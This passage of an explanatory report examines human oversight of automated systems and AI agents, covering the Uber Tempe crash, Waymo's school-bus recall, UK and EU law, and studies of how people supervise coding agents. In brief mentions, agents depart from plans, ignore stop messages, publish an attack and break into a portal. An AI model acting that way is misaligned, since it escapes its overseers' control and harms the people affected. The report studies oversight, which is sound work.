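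The Tempe centre's 16 supervisors could not have watched everything its 254 operators did, but they could have checked a sample. If a supervisor had looked at ten random moments from the trip that ended in the crash, there would have been about a 98% chance that at least one showed Vasquez looking down. One such moment would have proved little, since she was allowed to use a tablet on the dashboard, but it would have given the supervisor a reason to watch a few more minutes.

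About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped sending a second employee in each car to note unusual events on a laptop while the first watched the road. The new tablet made taking notes easier, so Uber gave both jobs to one operator, which let it run more cars. But a second employee could have spotted Herzberg and would have discouraged the operator from streaming a show.

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. When it resumed nine months later, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay and drove no faster than 25 mph. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to that person's supervisor. Research on attention has found that people are poor at watching automation that seldom fails, so Uber needed to monitor its overseers as well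 as instruct them.

### Prosecuting the operator but not the company

The Maricopa County prosecutor had worked with Uber before and passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that her office did not explain why. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. A judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

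It is easier to prove that one person was watching a television show than to prove a crime by a company whose mistakes were spread over several departments. The NTSB also named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but it listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It adopted its report eight months after the prosecutor's letter. The prosecutor saw no crime by Uber, but that does not show that Uber had done its duty.

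Vasquez was only partly a "liability sink", an overseer who takes the blame for a system she can't control, because an attentive person could have done her job that night and she chose to stream a show. Uber was separately responsible because it gave people a dull task, knew that some of them neglected it, and removed the colleague who might have noticed.

### School buses in Austin

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, both develops and deploys its driverless taxis. Remote staff can respond to a car's requests for help, but nobody on board can brake. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened an evaluation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo taxi driving round a stopped school bus. Waymo said the bus was blocking a driveway and its lights and stop sign weren't visible to the car, according to NewsNation's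 *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before, because the taxis were covering about two million miles a week.

The news from Atlanta prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check the cameras on its buses. None of its drivers had reported a problem, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the recordings showed that Waymo's cars had been illegally passing stopped buses since the start of term.

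| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | Bus cameras record 19 violations in Austin |
| 5 November | Waymo tells the district that software updates are in place |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes updating all the affected cars |
| 20 November | The district asks Waymo to stop driving at school hours |
| 1 December | Another car passes a stopped bus |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
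| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Further incidents |
| 23 January | NTSB opens an investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers, sets out the first 19 cases. The cars were averaging 1.5 violations a week, and five of the violations came after Waymo's reassurance of 5 November. In one, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had made deeper changes and could guarantee that the cars would obey the law.

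Four days later, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to stop (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused the district's request. The company said its 17 November update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

### What the recall changed

A recall normally brings cars back to a garage for repair. Waymo owned all the affected cars and had updated them more than three weeks before it filed the papers, so its recall corrected a fault without taking any car off the road. The recall also put the fault and the remedy on public record, with a date from which the regulator could count further incidents.

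Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the 20 August release until the 5 November release. That fault may not explain every case, since Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations in a count that began in May 2025, before the recalled software was released (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

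The update had also failed at least once before Waymo filed the recall. On 1 December, when every car already had it, one passed a bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. Fox Business reported the incident in *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

The violation of 12 January had a different cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports NTSB's preliminary finding that the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

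The car had deferred to a person, as the robot does in the off-switch game, but deferring helps only if the person judges correctly. Updating the driving software would not necessarily prevent this mistake. Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm such an answer, or have the car wait until the bus moves off. Waiting too readily has its own cost, though. In December 2025 Waymo's cars froze during a power failure in San Francisco and blocked other traffic, according to Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

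### Suspend, restrict or patch while running

By late November Waymo knew that its cars had repeatedly broken a rule that protects children. It could have suspended or restricted the service, but it chose to keep it running while engineers improved the software.

In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country, that none of the violations involved a collision, and that the company is confident it does better than human drivers. People in Austin often pass school buses illegally. School Transportation News reports a little over 7,000 such passes in the district, apparently in a year, or roughly 190 a week over about 36 school weeks, compared with 1.5 a week by Waymo's cars. If passengers who couldn't get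 a Waymo taxi went by ordinary car instead, the children might be no safer.

The comparison depends on how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus in Austin, which Waymo's statement doesn't include. On these numbers, the taxis did worse than other drivers if they made up fewer than about one in 130 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. The lack of collisions is also weak evidence, because two dozen violations without one would be unsurprising even if each carried a collision risk of several per cent.

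Even if Waymo's cars do better than the average driver, the other 7,000 violations are a weak defense for the company's 19 since August. Most of the other violations are separate mistakes by different people, and the district can deter many of those drivers with a fine. Waymo runs the same software in all its cars, knows that the software repeats the mistake, and can keep every car away from school buses with a single decision.

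Suspending the whole service would have been excessive, because Waymo knew when the danger arose and its cars could have kept running in the evenings, at weekends and during school holidays. A full suspension makes more sense when nobody can predict when or where the next deviation will happen, as with OpenAI's test agents. If Waymo's cars do crash less than human drivers, taking them all off the road would also have made some people less safe.

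The district proposed a restriction that matched the danger. It would have been expensive for Waymo because it covered more than eight hours of each school day, including both rush hours. Waymo could have offered something narrower, such as keeping its cars off bus routes at those times or putting drivers in them. A driver could at least brake, although Tempe showed that having one in the seat is not a complete safeguard.

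A company can reasonably keep its cars running while it patches them if the repair reaches them quickly and the company can check that it works. Waymo's repair reached the whole fleet within about two weeks. All 19 violations in the district's letter happened before the rollout finished, so on 20 November Waymo could fairly reply that the completed update should be given a chance to work. Waymo was less fair when it told the district on 5 November that the updates were in place. It could also have kept cars without the update away from school buses for those 12 days.

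The violation on 1 December weakened the case for continuing to operate, because Waymo could no longer assume that it had fixed the problem. CBS News counted at least four violations between the November update and late January. If schools were open for about seven of those weeks, the rate fell from 1.5 a week to about 0.6. The software had probably improved, but the cars still sometimes failed to stop for children.

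Waymo should have accepted a restriction from early December until it had tested the update around stopped school buses with no children present. It met the district that month to review data on the buses' light patterns, which would have been a good first step toward that. The district's condition was too strict, since no company can guarantee that a car will never break the law, but the two sides could have agreed on a required number of test encounters without a violation. Waymo was not the best judge of when the cars were safe enough, because it kept the fares while the children bore the risk.

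### The investigations so far

In November 2026 NHTSA closed its first evaluation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. "A majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The total is not public. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

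Neither statement shows whether the update worked. The period after the update may have been longer than the one before, and people were more likely to report a Waymo taxi once the story was in the news. But schools were closed for part of the time since March, and a car can break the law without getting a citation. NHTSA's query is meant to establish whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but the agency has not reached a finding.

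NTSB was still investigating the Austin incidents in March 2026, Land Line reports, and intends to recommend ways to prevent similar ones. NHTSA is also looking into a separate accident near a school in Santa Monica, where a Waymo taxi hit a child on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, Blad reports, and estimated with its own model that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. That may well be right, but braking fast for a child who runs into the road doesn't show that the car will wait for a school bus.

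In Austin, the people who wanted the cars to stop could do little more than ask. NTSB can only make recommendations, and NHTSA asked Waymo a question in its November 2025 email but gave no order.

### The British answer

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires each authorised vehicle to have an authorised self-driving entity, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The law firm CMS expects this entity usually to be the manufacturer or developer. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the government's authorisation must state how the self-driving feature switches on and off, and where and in what circumstances it meets the legal test for self-driving. According to Taylor Wessing, the government can suspend or change an authorisation while it investigates suspected grounds for withdrawing it, whereas the school district in Austin had no authority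 with that power to turn to.

Some cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey. While the self-driving feature is on, a person who is in a position to control the car but isn't controlling it is the "user-in-charge". Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), she is not criminally liable for the way the car drives. If it runs a red light, the company is responsible. The immunity doesn't cover her own condition or qualifications, such as being drunk or having no licence. PACTS (2024), a British road safety charity, adds that she remains responsible for matters such as maintenance and for taking control when the car requires it.

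The car issues a "transition demand", a timed signal for her to take over. Her immunity ends only after the car has issued the demand in the way its authorisation requires and the transition period has run out. She may still be protected from the consequences of what the car did earlier. Suppose it enters a bend too fast and she takes over just before it leaves the road. She commits no offence if the car's driving caused the accident and she drove as carefully as anyone could reasonably expect.

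In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to serve as a transition period. But British law alone would not have given Vasquez the immunity, because Uber's car was a prototype that depended on a person to watch it and could hardly have qualified for authorisation. The law can excuse the person in the seat because someone must first have judged that the car doesn't need that person to watch it.

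Other vehicles, including taxis like Waymo's, will have nobody in charge on board. As well as a self-driving entity, they need a licensed operator to oversee them, and the Act makes it an offence to use a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight. PACTS describes the operator's job as overseeing the parts of the journey other than driving. Responsibility for the remote assistant's wrong answer of 12 January would be hard to assign under this scheme, because the assistant wasn't driving but the answer sent the car past the bus. If the operator and the self-driving entity were different companies, each could blame the other.

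The section that defines the user-in-charge did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024, and the official text of 1 August 2024 still marked it as not in force. Anyone who wants to rely on the immunity should check whether the government has since brought the section into force. The immunity does not cover drivers of ordinary cars with cruise control or lane-keeping, because it applies only while an authorised feature is driving.

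The Act also gives the owner of the clothing shop no reason to stop reading the refund log. No public body has tested his agent. Its supplier closes its help desk at weekends and has not accepted responsibility for the refunds the agent pays.

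## How well people supervise agents

Someone at the clothing shop has to read the refund log, but that protects customers only if that person notices what is wrong. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied people who watch machines, and researchers have recently begun to measure how people watch AI agents.

### Long watches and lost practice

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. *Workload Transition* describes them as well trained and plainly motivated, yet they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Mackworth wanted to find the best length for a shift.

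Mackworth had people watch an unmarked clock face for two hours. The hand moved in small equal steps, and they had to report an occasional larger jump. Detection fell by 10% to 15% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL. Later laboratory studies found the same pattern, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research.

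Noyes reports that people did better with shorter watches, breaks and feedback, all of which a deployer can provide. The shop's manager can also close the log and finish it the next morning, whereas a radar operator had to see the blip when it appeared. Mackworth's results are therefore mainly evidence against making people watch live for long periods for rare events, as Uber's operator had to do in Tempe.

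In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that when designers automate the routine part of a job, the person who takes over when the machine fails gets the hardest cases and has had little practice on the easy ones. If the refund agent handles every return for a year, the staff who must replace it when it fails may no longer know how. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dilemma in AI generally, since relying on a system can erode the expertise people need to oversee it.

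### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, is the largest study of how people supervise agents. It covers millions of interactions with the company's models. Some came from business customers' own agents, where Anthropic could see only single actions. The evidence on supervision comes from Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic sells and whose sessions it could follow in full.

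New users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

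These two trends fit together. A user who approves each action rarely needs to interrupt, because she can refuse the next request. Once she lets the agent run without asking, interrupting is her main way to stop it. Approving each action may not involve much supervision, though. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* mentions a 93% approval rate for agents' requests, which could come from careful users with a good agent or from users who click "yes" without reading.

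Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. That is reasonable for code, which a programmer can usually restore from an earlier version, but it works less well for card refunds, because the money may be gone before anyone interrupts. The figures also don't show whether a user who never interrupted was watching the whole run and saw nothing wrong, or had stepped away. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may differ from new users in more than experience.

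Most turns are too short for attention to fade. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. By the end of one of those, someone who had watched it all would be well past the half hour in which the attention of Mackworth's volunteers declined most.

*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real coding sessions, gives lower figures. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they worked. More often, they let it finish and then told it what to correct. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, whereas Anthropic had found that on the most complex tasks, the agent asked more than twice as often as users interrupted. The two studies covered different users, so both could be right, but a deployer shouldn't count on an agent to ask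 whenever it needs help.

Users don't always get to approve an agent's actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June. In ChatGPT's agent mode, the researchers could not set any rules for the remote browser, so users could not approve or deny what the agent did there. Anthropic's Claude Cowork did not carry old permissions into new sessions, but reopening an old session restored the permissions the user had granted in it.

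Claude Code's default has also changed since Anthropic's study. In February, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings, according to Anthropic's text, reprinted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that by October, interactive sessions started in a mode where a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) approves actions instead of the user. A new user who approves nothing today may have kept the default without ever deciding to trust the agent.

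### What developers check and what they skip

Click counts don't show what people look at. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) instead draws on interviews of about an hour with 17 software developers, held in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, 13 had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

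Much of the supervision happened before the agent started working. Some developers wrote standing instructions and lists of things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. One used an agent that another team had configured and didn't know which model it ran on. Many drafted a plan with the agent and divided the work into small pieces they could test separately.

The people supervising the agents mostly did nothing during a run. Most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning, and the few who looked at the logs skimmed them. They noticed trouble indirectly, for example when a run took unusually long. Two of them found that correcting an agent partway through was unreliable, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

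The developers did most of their checking after the agent had written the code. One read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reading was slow because they hadn't written the code themselves, and each time the agent fixed something, they felt they had to review all of it again. One developer spent quite a while working out how to change a font size, a small example of the loss of skill through lack of practice that Bainbridge described.

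To save time, they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They accepted code because it passed its tests.
- They skimmed summaries and file names for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That is fair, but the shortcuts vary in quality. Good tests can catch many mistakes if the agent didn't write them to suit its own code. Relying on the plan is much weaker, because an agent that departs from its instructions can also depart from its plan. The shop's owner likewise assumes that the agent will follow his specification. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects removes the check where the developer is least able to spot a mistake. One developer read every line of a feature in a programming language he had not known a month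 earlier, found that "they looked legit", and released it.

The sample is small and comes mainly from one rich company, and the findings rely on what people said about themselves. The developers also gave their agents short tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch them. Agents now work for longer, and these interviews can't show whether people now watch them more closely.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

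Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection. The overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and intervenes once she has enough evidence. This can succeed only if the right information reaches her in time, she notices it, and she interprets it correctly. Knight Capital's staff lacked the right information because their screen didn't display the limits, and they failed to notice 97 emails. OpenAI's on-call staff noticed the message board on 27 June but concluded that the run could continue.

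To intervene, an overseer must also have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an available action that will work without unacceptable losses. Summer Yue had full authority over her email agent and wanted to stop it, but the messages she sent from her phone didn't stop it.

The framework is meant for finding weaknesses in oversight plans. When its designers applied it to hiring, for example, they found two official overseers who might each leave oversight to the other. They haven't measured whether deployers who use it prevent more harm.

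Signal detection also explains why rare faults are so hard to catch. Suppose the American retailer's agent again handles 10,000 refunds a month and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer flags 90% of the wrong refunds (hits) and 5% of the correct ones (false alarms). She therefore flags 18 wrong refunds and 499 of the 9,980 correct ones, so only about one flag in 29 is right. After a few weeks, she may start to dismiss flags without looking, or the retailer may ask her to flag fewer refunds.

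| Reviewer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags anything odd | 18 | 2 | 499 | 3.5% |
| Flags only strong cases | 15 | 5 | 100 | 13% |
| Tired, flags anything odd | 13 | 7 | 499 | 2.5% |

The top two rows describe the same ability to distinguish wrong refunds from correct ones, with different thresholds. Psychologists measure that ability as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The value of d′ is about 2.9 in the first two rows and falls to 2.0 in the bottom row, because the tired reviewer is worse at this.

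A retailer that counts only the mistakes a reviewer catches can't tell whether the reviewer is tired or has started to require stronger evidence before flagging a mistake, since either lowers the count. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes this criticism of much research on attention. Breaks may help a tired reviewer, but one who requires too much evidence needs different instructions.

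A retailer can also be worse off with the reviewer who catches the most wrong refunds. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches about 3.5 more wrong refunds, worth $1,750 at $500 each, but creates about 400 more alarms to investigate. The change saves money only if each investigation costs less than about $4. A customer whose refund the agent wrongly refused would probably still prefer the loose threshold, since the customer doesn't pay for the investigations.

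With only 20 mistakes a month to judge by, the retailer will also struggle to tell how good its reviewer is. It can plant a few wrong refunds in the records she reads and tell her afterwards which ones she missed. This measures the share she catches and gives her the kind of feedback that helped Mackworth's volunteers.

### Whether one error predicts another

An overseer who can't watch everything could watch more closely after a mistake, which makes sense if errors come in clusters. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using the logs of coding agents. In one session, an agent tried to open a file at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Three minutes later it reported that a set-up step was missing, although it had already inspected code containing that step.

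The model of the agent's errors is a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. In its simplest form, the rate at time t is λ(t) = μ + Σ αe^(−β(t−s)), where μ is the normal rate, α is the increase each error causes, β is how fast that increase decays, and the sum runs over all earlier errors, at times s. Suppose an agent normally makes one error an hour, and each error adds two an hour to that rate, with the addition halving every two minutes. Right after an error the rate is three an hour, and four minutes later it is 1.5. The full model distinguishes invalid actions from false statements about the project, and either kind can raise the rate of the other.

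The logs covered 163 sessions from five software projects. Yan and colleagues fitted the model to 85 sessions and tested it on the other 78, which contained 52 errors. The model predicted the timing of errors modestly better with the history of earlier errors than without it. The gain was 10.0 on a logarithmic scale (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), which makes the observed timing about 1.2 times as likely per error, on average. The history also helped to predict failures in a separate set of 950 test runs.

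The evidence for clustering is thin because only eight of the 78 test sessions had more than one error. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and their labels provisional. In an earlier test on 26 of these sessions, the result was compatible with no gain. Using history made the predictions slightly worse for one of the five projects.

Even a real pattern wouldn't show that the first error caused the next, since some tasks may be harder and produce several errors. A manager could still treat an error as a warning in that case, but correcting it wouldn't make the rest of the task easier. The warning may also be brief, because the model's memory of an error in these logs fades over a few minutes. A manager who reads the log every evening would learn of the error too late to take over during the risky period.

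Yan and colleagues then built a simulation in which a person and an agent take turns controlling a project. They assumed that a person's checking makes errors less likely to trigger others, but that her time is expensive. A computer program learned when to hand over control, and its policy scored better than leaving either the person or the agent in charge throughout. When the agent started in control and errors had half the normal tendency to trigger others, the person was in charge 0.9% of the time. This share rose to 46% at the normal tendency and 74% at one and a half times normal.

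The cost of supervision mattered almost as much. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of the normal level cut the person's share from 76% to 14%, and average errors per run rose from 5.1 to 6.2. A real deployer would probably respond to costs similarly, but the percentages come from invented settings, so the retailer can't use them to decide how much to supervise. The simulation also has no emergency stop and assumes that the overseer learns of errors promptly.

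### If nobody can do the watching

People generally accept that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. If overseers tire, skim and miss rare faults, a deployer may therefore seem to have no duty to watch its agent.

The studies suggest only that deployers shouldn't assign anyone to watch a screen for hours or read everything a fast agent produces, and shouldn't rely on that supervision if they do. A rested person can still check 50 refunds, read a complaint or switch off an agent that has plainly gone wrong. The developers in Dhanorkar's study didn't watch their agents live, but they did a lot of work before and after the run.

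The deployer also controls most of the conditions that Gaube and colleagues list, as the shop did when its manager faced 400 alerts a day. If the manager still can't catch a bad payment in time, the owner can limit the agent's powers or automate the stop. Yan and colleagues call permissions and separate environments the first line of defence, and leave the remaining risks to human supervision. Gaube and colleagues accept that people may not be able to oversee several interacting agents live, in which case deployers might have to set limits before launch.

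Limits and automatic stops can also fail. OpenAI's automatic stop didn't work on 20 September, and no cap on payments would have kept MJ Rathbun from publishing its attack. Strict limits can also take away something useful. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses one customer in 500, while the shop's staff used to wrongly refuse one in 100. Withdrawing the agent because nobody can watch every conversation would leave customers worse off.

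A low average error rate is a good argument for keeping the agent, but the deployer can make that argument only if someone regularly checks a sample of the agent's decisions, which people can do. A low average is not enough if the agent could do serious and permanent harm before anyone noticed. In that case, the deployer should restrict the agent until it can no longer do that harm or something can reliably stop it in time.

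Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Gaube and colleagues warn that merely appointing overseers can create an illusion of control. A shop owner can test his manager's oversight by planting wrong refunds in the agent's log. If she keeps missing them, he should change her task or tighten the agent's limits before he relies on her again.

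## What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

The EU AI Act will require some of this good practice, including giving overseers proper training and authority, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 26 lists what deployers of these systems must do. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed Article 26 but did not change its wording, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

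### Which agents are high-risk

The Act has no special rules for agents and, as Nannini and colleagues point out, doesn't define the term. An agent is an "AI system" like any other. It can be high-risk because it is part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as certain medical devices. It can also be high-risk because it does a job in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, education and the justice system.

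An agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates is therefore high-risk. One that writes code or processes invoices usually isn't, though it would be if it also assessed people's creditworthiness. The clothing shop's refund agent isn't on the list either, so the shop has no duties under Article 26. The transparency rules in Article 50 can still apply to such an agent, and they took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *AI Act update* by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. These rules may require the shop to tell customers that they are dealing with AI, but they don't require anyone to read the refund log.

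A system used in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A program that sorts applications by job title might qualify. This exception never covers a system that profiles people by automatically assessing characteristics such as their likely performance at work, so it is unlikely to cover a recruiter's agent that scores candidates.

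Article 26 also wouldn't cover several of the agents that have caused trouble. The Act places no deployer duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, which probably includes the operator of MJ Rathbun. It doesn't apply to testing before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, so OpenAI's test agents would probably be exempt. Driverless cars come under EU vehicle law, and only a few articles of the Act apply to them.

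A deployer can take on more duties through the instructions it writes. Suppose a firm buys a general office agent and instructs it to screen job applicants. Under Article 25, the firm has changed the agent's intended purpose to a high-risk one, so it becomes the provider (the Act's word for the developer) and takes on a provider's duties. The company that sold the agent must normally help the firm meet those duties, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

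### What Article 26 requires

Article 26 first requires deployers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions for use. These instructions cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and how people should oversee it. Deployers that control the input data must also make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

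The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A manager who needs an absent director's consent to switch the system off probably lacks the authority, and one who has to handle 400 alerts a day without help probably lacks the support. The deployer must also tell job applicants and others affected by decisions in the Annex III areas that it is using a high-risk system.

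The deployer must monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use". It must keep any logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Six months may be too short if the deployer discovers a fault in the eighth month that was there from the start.

The deployer's next obligation depends on what it has learned. The table is based on paragraph 5 of the article, as it appears in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

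| What the deployer has | Whom it must tell, and when | Must it suspend use? |
|---|---|---|
| Information relevant to the provider's own monitoring | The provider, with no stated deadline | No |
| Reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | The provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, without undue delay | Yes |
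| A serious incident that it has identified | Immediately: the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities | Not because of the incident alone, but it will usually also reveal a risk |

The market surveillance authority is the national regulator that enforces the Act. An importer brings a foreign company's system onto the EU market, and a distributor is another firm in the supply chain that makes the system available.

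A deployer needs only a reason to think there may be a risk to suspend use, even if it has no proof and no one has been harmed. A serious incident, by contrast, must have led, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for leaving the threshold of seriousness vague. A deployer that isn't sure whether an incident is serious enough can still act on the risk, and it then has to tell the provider and the authority anyway.

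If the deployer can't reach the provider after a serious incident, the provider's reporting rules apply to the deployer, with any necessary changes, so the deployer can't simply wait until the provider is available.

### What the provider must do

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse a result. The design must also help them stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems. When they press "stop", the system must halt in a safe state. For a recruitment agent, that could mean finishing or cancelling a batch of emails, so that it doesn't reject half the candidates and leave the others without a reply.

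Human oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system or identify them for the deployer to carry out. For instance, the provider's instructions for use could require staff to approve every rejection.

The provider must also keep monitoring the system after selling it. *Article 72*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires it to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, including data that deployers may supply. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, this helps providers improve their systems and correct faults in good time. The provider can compare results from dozens of firms, but it will find less if deployers don't monitor their own results.

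Article 73 covers serious incidents. The provider must report one to the authority in the country where it happened, as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets these outer limits:

- 15 days in general
- 10 days if someone has died
- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means one that harms people in several member states

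The provider's 15 days run from when it "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If that includes a deployer that hasn't yet told anyone, most of the 15 days could pass before the provider learns of the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate and correct the fault, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

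Neither Article 26 nor Article 73 requires anyone to inform the victims. An organization in the position of Services Australia, which didn't know that an agent had broken into its portal, would have to hope that the regulator told it.

### Whether either set of instructions ends the duty to monitor

Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk agent to monitor it. This duty continues even if the deployer follows the provider's instructions for use, which explain how to run the agent, and writes a perfect specification of what the agent should do.

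The Act requires a deployer to suspend use of the system if using it according to the provider's instructions may create a risk. The drafters therefore expected that a deployer could follow the instructions perfectly and still have to stop using the system.

The instructions for use affect how much monitoring the deployer owes, but they don't remove the duty to monitor. If they call for a monthly review of 100 decisions, a firm that does this carefully has a good argument that it has monitored enough, especially as Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own staff and resources. It still can't ignore a credible complaint that arrives between reviews, because the complaint may give it reason to suspect a risk.

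Article 26 doesn't mention the deployer's specification. A good specification may help keep the agent within its intended use, but the deployer must still monitor the system's operation, because a specification doesn't show how the system is actually operating. The duty to suspend use is the same whether the agent broke the specification or the specification didn't cover the case. Article 26 requires monitoring before anything has gone wrong, unlike California's AB 316, which removes one defence after harm has occurred.

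The Act treats banks and other financial institutions as having met the monitoring duty if they comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. Those rules bind the institution itself, so this exception does not support an owner who relies on the instructions he has given his agent.

### A recruitment agent on the first day

Suppose Article 26 already applies, and a hotel company in Vienna uses an agent that it bought directly from a software company in Dublin. The agent reads applications, ranks the candidates and emails the rejections. The hotel's instructions forbid it to consider where applicants come from. The recruitment manager checks last month's decisions and finds that the agent rejected 57 of the 60 applicants from eastern Slovakia, but only half of the other 540.

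These figures are a good reason to suspect a risk to fundamental rights, so the manager should stop the agent before she looks for the cause. They don't prove that the agent broke its instructions, since the Slovak applicants may have lacked the German the job requires.

| Who | What to do on the first day |
|---|---|
| Recruitment manager | Stop the agent, hold any unsent rejections, and alert whoever sends legal notices for the hotel |
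| Hotel company | Suspend use, keep the logs, and tell the software company and the Austrian authority. If it has identified a serious incident, tell the software company first |
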